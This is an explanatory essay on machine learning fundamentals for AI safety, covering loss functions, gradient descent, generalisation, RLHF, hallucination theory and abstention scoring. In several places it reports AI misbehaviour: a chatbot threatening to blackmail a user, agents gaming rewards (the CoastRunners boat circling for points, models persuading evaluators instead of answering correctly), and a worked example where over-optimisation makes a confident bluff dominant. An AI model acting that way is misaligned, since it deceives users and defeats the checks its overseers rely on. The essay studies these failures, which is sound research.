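# Machine learning fundamentals for AI safety: how loss functions, generalisation and reinforcement learning explain failures

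## How a model is trained, and what researchers disagree about

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of writing their rules by hand. To make a spam filter, for example, a programmer collects emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, then runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its answers match the marks. The adjusted program is called a model. Chatbots, image generators and coding agents are models of this kind or products built around one.

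Engineers choose the examples, the scoring and the adjusting procedure, but nobody writes down the behaviour that results. This is awkward for safety because the behaviour is mostly, but not always, what they hoped for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin one of its users, which no one had intended. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies such failures and how to prevent them, look for many of the causes in training, but they disagree about which part of training explains the most. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the parts are.

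### Parameters, loss and one step of gradient descent

The numbers inside a model that training adjusts are its parameters. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, introduce them with a small model that decides whether a film review is positive. The model counts certain things in the review (words like "great", words like "awful"), multiplies each count by a weight, and adds everything up together with a constant. It then puts the sum z through the sigmoid function,

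σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights and the constant are the parameters. A large language model has billions of them, in many layers, but each layer does recognisably similar work.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In the textbook's example, the model gives a review a 0.70 chance of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If it is negative, the right answer got a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss is zero when the right answer gets a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss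 than a hesitant one.

Gradient descent is the procedure that does the adjusting. It makes repeated small changes to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single parameter w the rule is

new w = old w − (step size) × (slope of the loss at the old w).

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and no inputs, and it predicts "yes" with probability σ(w). Suppose the right answer is "yes", w starts at 0 and the step size is 1. Since σ(0) = 0.50, the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The slope of −ln σ(w) is σ(w) − 1, which is the prediction minus the right answer, counting "yes" as 1. At w = 0 the slope is −0.50. Subtracting 1 × (−0.50) from 0 moves w to 0.50, which raises the probability of "yes" to σ(0.50) = 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47. The next step starts from a smaller error (−0.38) and moves w to 0.88, which brings the probability to 0.71 and the loss to 0.35. The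 steps shrink as the error shrinks. Training more or less repeats this process many times, with a great many weights at once.

In Jurafsky and Martin's worked step, the review is positive and contains three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The slope for each weight is the same error, −0.5, times the count of that kind of word, so the weight on positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight on negative words also rises, to 0.10. After one step the model treats "awful" as mild evidence of a good review, because negative words were present when the right answer was "positive". Jurafsky and Martin expect later examples, bad reviews full of negative words, to push that weight below zero, and with ordinary data they would. But the correction has to come from the examples. If every good review in the collection happened to mention popcorn and no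 bad one did, the procedure would put weight on popcorn and no example would remove it.

Engineers rarely use one example per step. They usually average the slope over a batch of, say, 512 or 1,024 examples, which makes the path less jumpy. The film-review model is unusual because its loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Networks with many layers have no such guarantee, so where their training ends up can depend on where it began.

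### Training data and test data

Low loss on the examples is not what anybody is after. A spam filter is for tomorrow's email. The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training examples come, together with their frequencies, and Wang (2025), in *Safety in Generative AI*, a university course, separates two averages that are easy to run together:

training loss = (1/m) × the sum of the losses on the m training examples

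population loss = the expected loss on a fresh example from the whole distribution

Engineers can calculate the training loss exactly, but they want to know the population loss, which is the average loss on new examples from the same distribution. They can only estimate it, by holding some data back. Suppose someone has 1,000 labelled emails, trains a model on 800 and keeps 200 as test data. If the average loss is 0.05 on the 800 and 0.60 on the 200, the model has memorised much of its training data and learned little that applies to new emails. The difference between the population loss and the training loss is called the generalisation gap, and here it is about 0.55.

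Test data of this sort reveal memorising but not the popcorn problem, because the test emails or reviews come from the same pile as the training examples and share its peculiarities. Wang writes that machine learning is only "guaranteed to work" when the training examples and the new data come independently from the same distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. When there is one, a good test score on the old distribution supports much weaker conclusions.

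### How a language model gets made

Training a current language model takes several stages, and the signal changes from one to the next.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of writing. The loss is the cross-entropy from above, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. It equals minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39. No one needs to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

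Pretraining produces a base model, which can respond to a request by continuing the text instead of answering. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), another chapter of the same textbook, gives two early examples from OpenAI's GPT. When a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about gravity. When another user asked for "The small dog" in French, it continued the sentence in English. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a document but useless as answers. The chapter attributes the problem to the training objective, because a model can be good at predicting words without being helpful or harmless.

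Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next stage. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which in this stage are instructions paired with good responses. The loss function does not change. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now come from a response somebody wanted. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding just 500 safety examples to a large set of ordinary instructions made the models' answers substantially less harmful.

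After that comes reinforcement learning, which needs some vocabulary of its own. The model no longer gets a right answer to copy. It makes an attempt, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is the number that an action or a finished attempt receives. The grader is whatever assigns it: a program, a learned model or a person. The policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in reinforcement learning the model itself is the policy. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

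the sum, over possible attempts, of (probability of the attempt under the policy) × (its reward).

If a policy gives the right answer with probability 0.2, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.2. Raising that probability to 0.5 raises the expected reward to 0.5. Nobody has to write out the right answer, because the grader only has to recognise it. This is much of the appeal of reinforcement learning, since people can often judge a result they couldn't have produced. It also means that the model can only be rewarded for answers it produces.

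Language models get their rewards mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use it to grade new ones. In one pair from the textbook, about garlic as a cold remedy, people preferred an answer saying that it may help but will make you smell to one calling it perhaps among the best natural antibiotics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running the code. Heintz's university lecture *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (2026) gives the current recipe as next-token pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training for general quality and safety, and then targeted reinforcement learning where strong rewards are available. In practice, developers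 go back and forth between these methods and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

### What people want, what gets scored, what the model does

Much confusion in this subject comes from conflating what people want, what the training process scores, and what the trained model does.

Even a simple classifier is trained on a different measure from the one its owner cares about. The owner of a spam filter wants few mistakes, but the number of mistakes makes a poor training signal because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. Engineers instead train on cross-entropy, a surrogate that does have a slope. This substitution is mostly harmless for a spam filter, but it becomes less so as the goal gets vaguer. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as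 conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. Picking out the picture tiles with a traffic light in them is fairly easy to specify, but "be helpful and honest" is harder, so whoever trains a chatbot has to replace it with some measurable quantity, called a proxy.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can become misaligned, meaning it tends to act against what its developers, users or society intend. Each corresponds to one of the gaps between the three things.

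Goal misspecification occurs when the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The evaluators wanted correct answers, but the score measured whether they were convinced. Scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming.

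Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training and ends up doing something other than what was scored. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old position. The scoring was not at fault. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a system can pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct, and adds the important qualification that the system pursues that goal *competently*. The coin agent meets this condition because it still navigated the level well, unlike an agent that walks into walls on an unfamiliar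 level.

(What goal did it learn, exactly? Bengio and colleagues describe the agent as going to the coin's original location, and in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* the learned goal is "go to the end of the level". In training those were the same place. Behaviour often fits several goals equally well, for the people watching as much as for the learning procedure.)

A rough way to tell the two routes apart is to ask what score the bad behaviour would have earned in training. The persuasive wrong answer would have earned a high score, so the score was at fault. Running past the coin would have earned nothing, but in every training level, reaching the coin's usual spot also meant reaching the coin, so the model never lost reward for aiming at the spot. The coin case could also be called a misspecification, because the designers specified the task by choosing the levels and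 chose them badly. It is cleaner to use "specification" only for the scoring rule and to count the choice of training situations under generalisation, but people who draw the line elsewhere will classify some failures differently even if they agree on the facts. A system can also have both problems at once, when the score is flawed and what the model learned from it carries over badly to new situations.

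### Four views of what matters most

The two routes describe where a failure is located, but not which part of training contributes most to it. Researchers hold four broad views on that question.

One view is that failures come mainly from the objective. Training raises or lowers whatever score the engineers choose, so where that score differs from what people want, successful training will produce behaviour that differs too. On this view, researchers should look for both the cause and the cure in the score.

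On the generalisation view, many different rules fit any finite set of examples, so even a perfect score on those examples doesn't determine which rule the model will apply in new situations. This view explains failures by the choice of examples and by the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions that fit the data over others.

A third group would start with reinforcement learning, because there the model trains on its own attempts, and training strengthens any tactic that scores well, including ones no person would have demonstrated. On this view, researchers need to explain which attempts the model makes and which of them are rewarded.

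The pretraining view is that by the time anyone grades a model's answers, the model has already learned from human writing how a great many kinds of people and fictional characters speak and act. On this view, later training mostly selects among these personas (consistent characters that a language model can take on) and adjusts them.

Many researchers hold more than one of these views and differ in emphasis. Shah and colleagues, who made the case for misgeneralisation, also treat specification gaming as a real mechanism. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes both as ways misaligned agency may arise from reward maximisation, which gives reinforcement learning a part in each. Emphasis still decides what researchers work on, since those who blame the score will focus on graders and those who blame the pretraining text will focus on changing it.

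It also leads to different expectations, and on three questions they are different enough for experiments to bear on them.

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on reward comes to pursue reward. The model may repeat behaviour that reward has strengthened without any regard to reward itself, much as the coin agent ran to the end of the level. Or it may be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behaviour according to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The two can look identical in training, but researchers can distinguish them by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

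How far does trained misbehaviour spread? A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might cheat only on those tests, cheat on any task with a similar loophole, or start lying to users about matters unrelated to code.

A better grader narrows the gap between what people want and what is scored, but how much it helps with the other gap is an open question. A more capable model may fail less because it better understands what people mean, but it may also be better at finding flaws in the scoring. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence for the second possibility, finding that more capable AI systems seem more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that the feedback mistakenly rewards.

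Taken alone, and stated more firmly than most of their holders would state them, the views predict roughly this:

| View | Does it come to pursue reward? | How far does misbehaviour spread? | Do better graders and more capable models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Tends towards yes, since tracking the score is a reliable way to score well | As far as the score pays for it | Better graders help a great deal; a more capable model under the same flawed grader does worse |
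| Generalisation | Only if the examples and the inductive bias favour that goal over others that fit | Depends on what the bad examples have in common, and on what else is in the training set | Better graders leave the failures in situations that training never covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, if attempts that reason about the grader occur and win reward | To tasks where the reinforced tactics still work | Better graders close some routes, and stronger models find others |
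| Pretraining | Not by default; the model mostly acts out a character from its text | Widely, if the bad examples change which character it takes on | Graders alone do less than one would hope; the text and the character matter as well |

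## The case for the training objective: what an average loss rewards

Gradient descent lowers the average loss and uses no other measure of how good a model is. If a model that behaves dangerously has a lower average loss than one that doesn't, training that works perfectly will produce the dangerous model. People who look first to the training objective to explain failures think this accounts for a large share of them. The clearest cases come from ordinary supervised learning and from pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

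### Losses that stand in for something else

Cross-entropy is one substitute for the number of mistakes a spam filter makes. The hinge loss is another, and it is simple enough to show where a substitute and the real quantity part ways. Say the filter gives each email a score s, positive for spam and negative for anything else, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. Then

zero-one loss = 1 if y × s is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise

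hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)

The average zero-one loss is the error rate. The hinge loss, a common surrogate for it, is zero for an answer that is right by some margin, small for one that is narrowly right, and larger the further a wrong answer lies on the wrong side. Its graph is convex, which means it never curves downwards. *Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2012) explains that such surrogates are used because convexity makes optimisation efficient, and adds that the choice of surrogate is often as fundamental as the choice of which models to consider.

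The hinge loss is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a filter with an average hinge loss near zero makes few mistakes. When no available filter gets near zero, the one with the lowest average loss may not make the fewest mistakes. Suppose one filter sorts nine emails out of ten correctly by a wide margin and gets the tenth badly wrong, with a score of 9 on the wrong side. Its loss on that email is 10, and its average is 1.0. A second filter sorts seven correctly by a wide margin and gets three wrong, each by only 0.2, for a loss of 1.2 each and an average of 0.36. Training selects the second filter because its average loss is lower, even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

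Anyone can at least count a spam filter's mistakes afterwards. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats this gap as a mild case of a problem that gets worse as tasks get harder to specify. Its main example is driving. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a loss function. A natural substitute is imitation, in which engineers record human drivers and train a network to give high probability to the paths they took. But many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. A network that learned to roll through would have a lower loss than one that stopped, and a bigger network with more data would only copy the habit more accurately.

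(Some tasks need no substitute. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides whether the proof is valid, then the score and the goal are the same thing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present this as an exceptional case.)

### How an average hides rare disasters

Imitation would have another fault even if every human drove perfectly. On a wide road, a driver can keep slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and either is fine. The network can't predict which the driver will choose, so it has to spread its probability over many paths, and any error in the spread adds a little to the loss. Most driving is like this. Hazards are rare, so they contribute little to the average loss even when the network handles them badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine a network that meets a hazard and assigns a 50% probability to hitting it and 50% to going round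 it. If the human driver went round it, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If one case in a thousand is a hazard, this adds about 0.0007 to the average.

They then compare two models, A and B. A is better on wide roads but worse in rare hazards, and they conclude that it may score better on the loss yet be catastrophically worse at the real task. They make this argument in words, but a few invented numbers illustrate how easily it happens.

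| Model | Loss on routine cases (99.9%) | Loss on hazards (0.1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 5.0 | 0.4945 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4996 |

A's average is 0.999 × 0.49 + 0.001 × 5.0 = 0.4945, which is lower than B's, although A's loss on hazards is 50 times B's. If these are cross-entropy losses, a loss of 5.0 means that A typically gave the human's evasive manoeuvre a probability below 1%, while B gave it about 90%. Hazards would have to be roughly twice as common, at a little over 0.2% of cases, for B to have the lower average. The optimiser worked as intended, and the result generalises in the narrow sense that A would also have the lower average loss on test data from the same roads.

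More driving of the same kind doesn't change the proportions, and it takes a great deal of driving to see the worst cases at all. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would cover 100 million miles, on average, for each fatal event.

The natural remedy is to change which losses are averaged. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over only the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. At each step, the training procedure computes the loss of every example in a batch, finds the cutoff for the worst ones, and adjusts the parameters using only the examples with losses above it. If every routine case had the same loss, A's average over its worst 1% of cases would be 0.94 and B's would be 0.50, so this procedure would pick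 B. The paper's driving agent became safer in rare events but performed somewhat worse in common ones.

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) considers the extreme case of training on the single worst example. It warns that a lower loss on the hardest training cases may not carry over to new cases, and gives conditions under which even a few rare examples are enough for it to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose giving each requirement its own loss, set of situations and pass mark, as part of a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning. If the pass marks were 0.55 for routine driving and 0.20 for hazards, B would pass both and A would fail the second, however low A's loss on wide roads.

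### Confident falsehoods after pretraining

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained no false statements.

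Minimising average loss can favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose the training distribution contains many sentences of the form "so-and-so was born on", each followed by a date, and the model has to complete one about a person absent from the training data. No pattern connects names to birthdays, so its best option is to give each date a probability of 1/365, for an expected loss of ln 365, or 5.9. If it instead moves 90% of its probability to "I don't know", each date gets a tenth of what it had, and the expected loss rises to 8.2, because people who begin such a sentence finish it with a date. The model with the lower loss therefore produces a date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Spelling, by contrast, has regularities, so examples of some words help the model spell others.

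Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with marking. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors. Mix valid texts from the training distribution, half and half, with errors picked uniformly at random. Then use the language model as a marker: it counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid texts,

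error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when marking) − V/E − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of genuine text that does.

The proof handles two kinds of marking mistake. If the marker accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability above 1/E, but the text makes up only 1/(2E) of the mixture. This difference produces the factor of 2. If the marker rejects a valid text, the model assigns that text too little probability. A calibrated model must then assign the missing probability to other texts below the cutoff, and most of it goes to errors because few of those texts can be valid.

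The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible texts. It is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid answers and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues derive from the loss that δ should be small. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down together would lower the cross-entropy, so a well-trained base model should end up with δ close to zero.

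For facts without any pattern they prove something more specific. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training set, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). This version also assumes that each question has one right answer, which chance picks independently of all the others, that there is one way of writing it, and that "I don't know" always counts as valid. The share s comes from an idea of Alan Turing's: the proportion of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new.

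Their main example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This leaves out the small terms in the bound, which can lower it substantially. With 100 million training examples the bound is about 18%, less δ, and with one million it is only about 8%, less δ.

This account fits national capitals, which the training text repeats very often and which models rarely get wrong, but it fits citations poorly. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the preprint's successor, published in *Nature*. They suggest another cause, that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database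 would. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but doesn't separate them by experiment. The citation study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure real works with unanswerable ones, so that the model's ability stays nearly constant while the honest answer changes.

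Others dispute the whole diagnosis. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) holds that hallucination is an inevitable consequence of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and cites a proof by Xu and colleagues in support. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the proof as showing that no computable model can agree with a computable source of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues counter that a simple program would never hallucinate if it used stored answers for a fixed list of questions and a calculator for arithmetic, and responded "I don't know" to everything else.

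The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. Xu and colleagues' result rules out a model that always answers correctly, whereas the model in the counterexample avoids errors by usually not answering. The counterexample does show that a model can escape the 2025 theorem by matching its training text less well, since the theorem limits only models that match it closely. The earlier theory it grew from is tied even more closely to the text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that theory is anything the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true.

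### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps the guesses

Later training could, in principle, teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers test models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above 0, as with the birthday guess, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

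Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 3 of them right and scores 73, while giving users 27 false answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave some. A 2026 paper by the same authors includes a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

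This step of the argument is weaker than the one about pretraining, because benchmark scores aren't a loss function and don't directly update the parameters. They are supposed to shape the model indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The link is direct when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same scoring scheme. If the checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, guessing earns reward in training too.

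### Paying for "I don't know"

The repair is an old one from school examinations: subtract marks for wrong answers. Choose a confidence level t, and let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and both guesses lose points. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The 2026 paper has it right.)

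Penalties for errors also appear in earlier research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that widely used tests should adopt this practice. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry, so no fixed level of caution suits every question. If the question states the penalty, a model could adjust its caution to match.

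The 2026 paper tried this on four leading models of 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested each model with a simple protection against hallucination: the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the protection lowered every model's score. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the protection raised every score.

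| Model | Accuracy, without → with protection | Score under a stated 1-point penalty, without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

So a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thrown away a working protection. This is good evidence for the claim about incentives, but weaker evidence about whether the repair makes models honest, because the experiment changed how a test scored finished models and did not train any. The results without the protection are discouraging on honesty. The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

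To follow the rule, a model must have a decent estimate of its own chance of being right and must act on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models act on their confidence. It measured their confidence on 1,000 questions, let them abstain on the same questions, and related the abstentions to confidence while controlling for difficulty. It concludes that confidence does drive the decision to abstain. A model could still use the wrong cutoff. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) has models state their confidence and varies only the penalty in the prompt, which can expose a model that reports doubt but answers anyway.

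*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses Kalai and colleagues' wording to examine the same distinction in open models, between following the stated threshold and abstaining more whenever a scoring rule appears, whatever number it contains. In one condition, the prompt supplies a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, so the model only has to compare that probability with the threshold. A model that fails in this condition is failing to apply the rule, since it does not have to judge its own confidence.

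Training a model on the rule has been harder than the algebra suggests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier, failed attempt that put a different target in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The researchers behind that attempt blamed noise from sampling targets across the whole range, which made it hard for the model to learn one consistent strategy. The newer work still aims for a single model that follows any target. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains with a rescaled form of the same rule (at a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85) and warns that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its true probability of success. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applied the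 nine-point penalty to engineering problems, some with impossible specifications, and gives the same warning about its formula.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Someone who puts generalisation first can accept all of this and still object that a better loss only determines what the model does on inputs like those in training. Suppose training with the three-point penalty has worked. On familiar questions, when the model is 95% confident it is right 95% of the time, and those answers earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average. Then it meets a new kind of question, where it is still 95% confident but right only 40% of the time. It answers, because 95% confidence is high enough under the scoring rule, and averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points. Training never penalised this overconfidence because it included no questions of this kind, so the model still misleads people even though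 the repaired loss is correct.

Part of the reply is that the objection rests on too narrow a definition of "the objective". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of situations as part of the proxy, along with the loss function, so when a team finds that its model fails on some kind of input, it can add that input as a separate requirement with its own pass mark. They also propose holding back entire requirements from training, as engineers do with test examples, and checking whether the model meets them anyway. That would at least let people measure how well the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

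This reply is reasonable, but making it means conceding a good deal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove, under strong assumptions, that their training method satisfies the requirements it trains on, but they leave open how many requirements a model must meet before we can expect it to meet others. A team can also hold back only the requirements it has thought of. A driving model that meets every requirement about stop signs and hazards may still do the wrong thing when a police officer waves it through a red light, and whether it does depends on what it learned from the other cases.

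## The case for the training objective: rewards that stand in for what people want

The losses so far compare a model's output with real data, such as a label, a human driver's path or the next word of a document. Reinforcement learning has no such comparison, so the reward has to convey everything people want. People who blame the objective draw much of their best evidence from reinforcement learning, because trial and error can lead a model to behave very differently from any person, and a reward that worked for ordinary behaviour can fail when the model behaves this way.

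### The boat race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

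The learning procedure worked well, since circling earned more points than racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for steps toward a goal so that it can start learning before it reaches the goal. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that every position is assigned a number and the agent is rewarded by the change in that number. If later rewards aren't discounted, a boat that circles back to where it started then earns no net reward from the circle.

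Clark and Amodei thought that learning from human demonstrations would have avoided the problem, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have too. A person watching the burning boat go in circles can see that it isn't racing. Chatbot developers build the reward itself from human judgements.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

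P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the same sigmoid as in the film-review model. If answer a has a reward of 1 and answer b a reward of 0, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is again cross-entropy. It is 0.31 if the person did pick a and 1.31 if the person picked b, in which case gradient descent lowers r(a) and raises r(b). Only differences matter, since adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing alone, but a lead of 3 over another answer means that the reward model expects people to prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time.

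Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective for reinforcement learning with such a reward model:

maximise (expected reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model that training started with. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's new probability times the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. Engineers add this penalty because people mostly compared answers of the kind the starting model writes, and the reward model is least reliable on other kinds.

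This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = (starting probability) × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π*. A few lines of algebra turn the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*. Real training only approximates the solution, but the formula shows what it is approximating. Each answer starts from its old probability and grows by a factor that is exponential in its reward, and a small β makes that factor enormous for the highest-scoring answers.

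### Over-optimisation with three answers

Suppose a model can respond to some question in only three ways: with a vague answer, a useful answer or a confident bluff. The starting model gives these probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. Their true values to the user are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is right about the vague and useful answers, which it scores 0 and 1, but the bluff reads impressively and gets a 4. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

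| | Vague | Useful | Bluff | KL | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 3.03 | 2.40 | −0.64 |

At first, training moves probability from the vague answer to the useful one, as it should. The true average peaks at about 0.45, when β is slightly above 1, and then collapses. An engineer who could see only the proxy column would think the last step was by far the best.

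The bluff's proxy reward is 3 points higher than the useful answer's, so training multiplies the odds of the bluff relative to the useful answer by exp(3/β). This factor is 4.5 at β = 2, 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. Before training, the useful answer was 299 times as likely as the bluff, so the bluff remains rare at β = 2 and β = 1 but becomes the most common of the three answers at β = 0.5.

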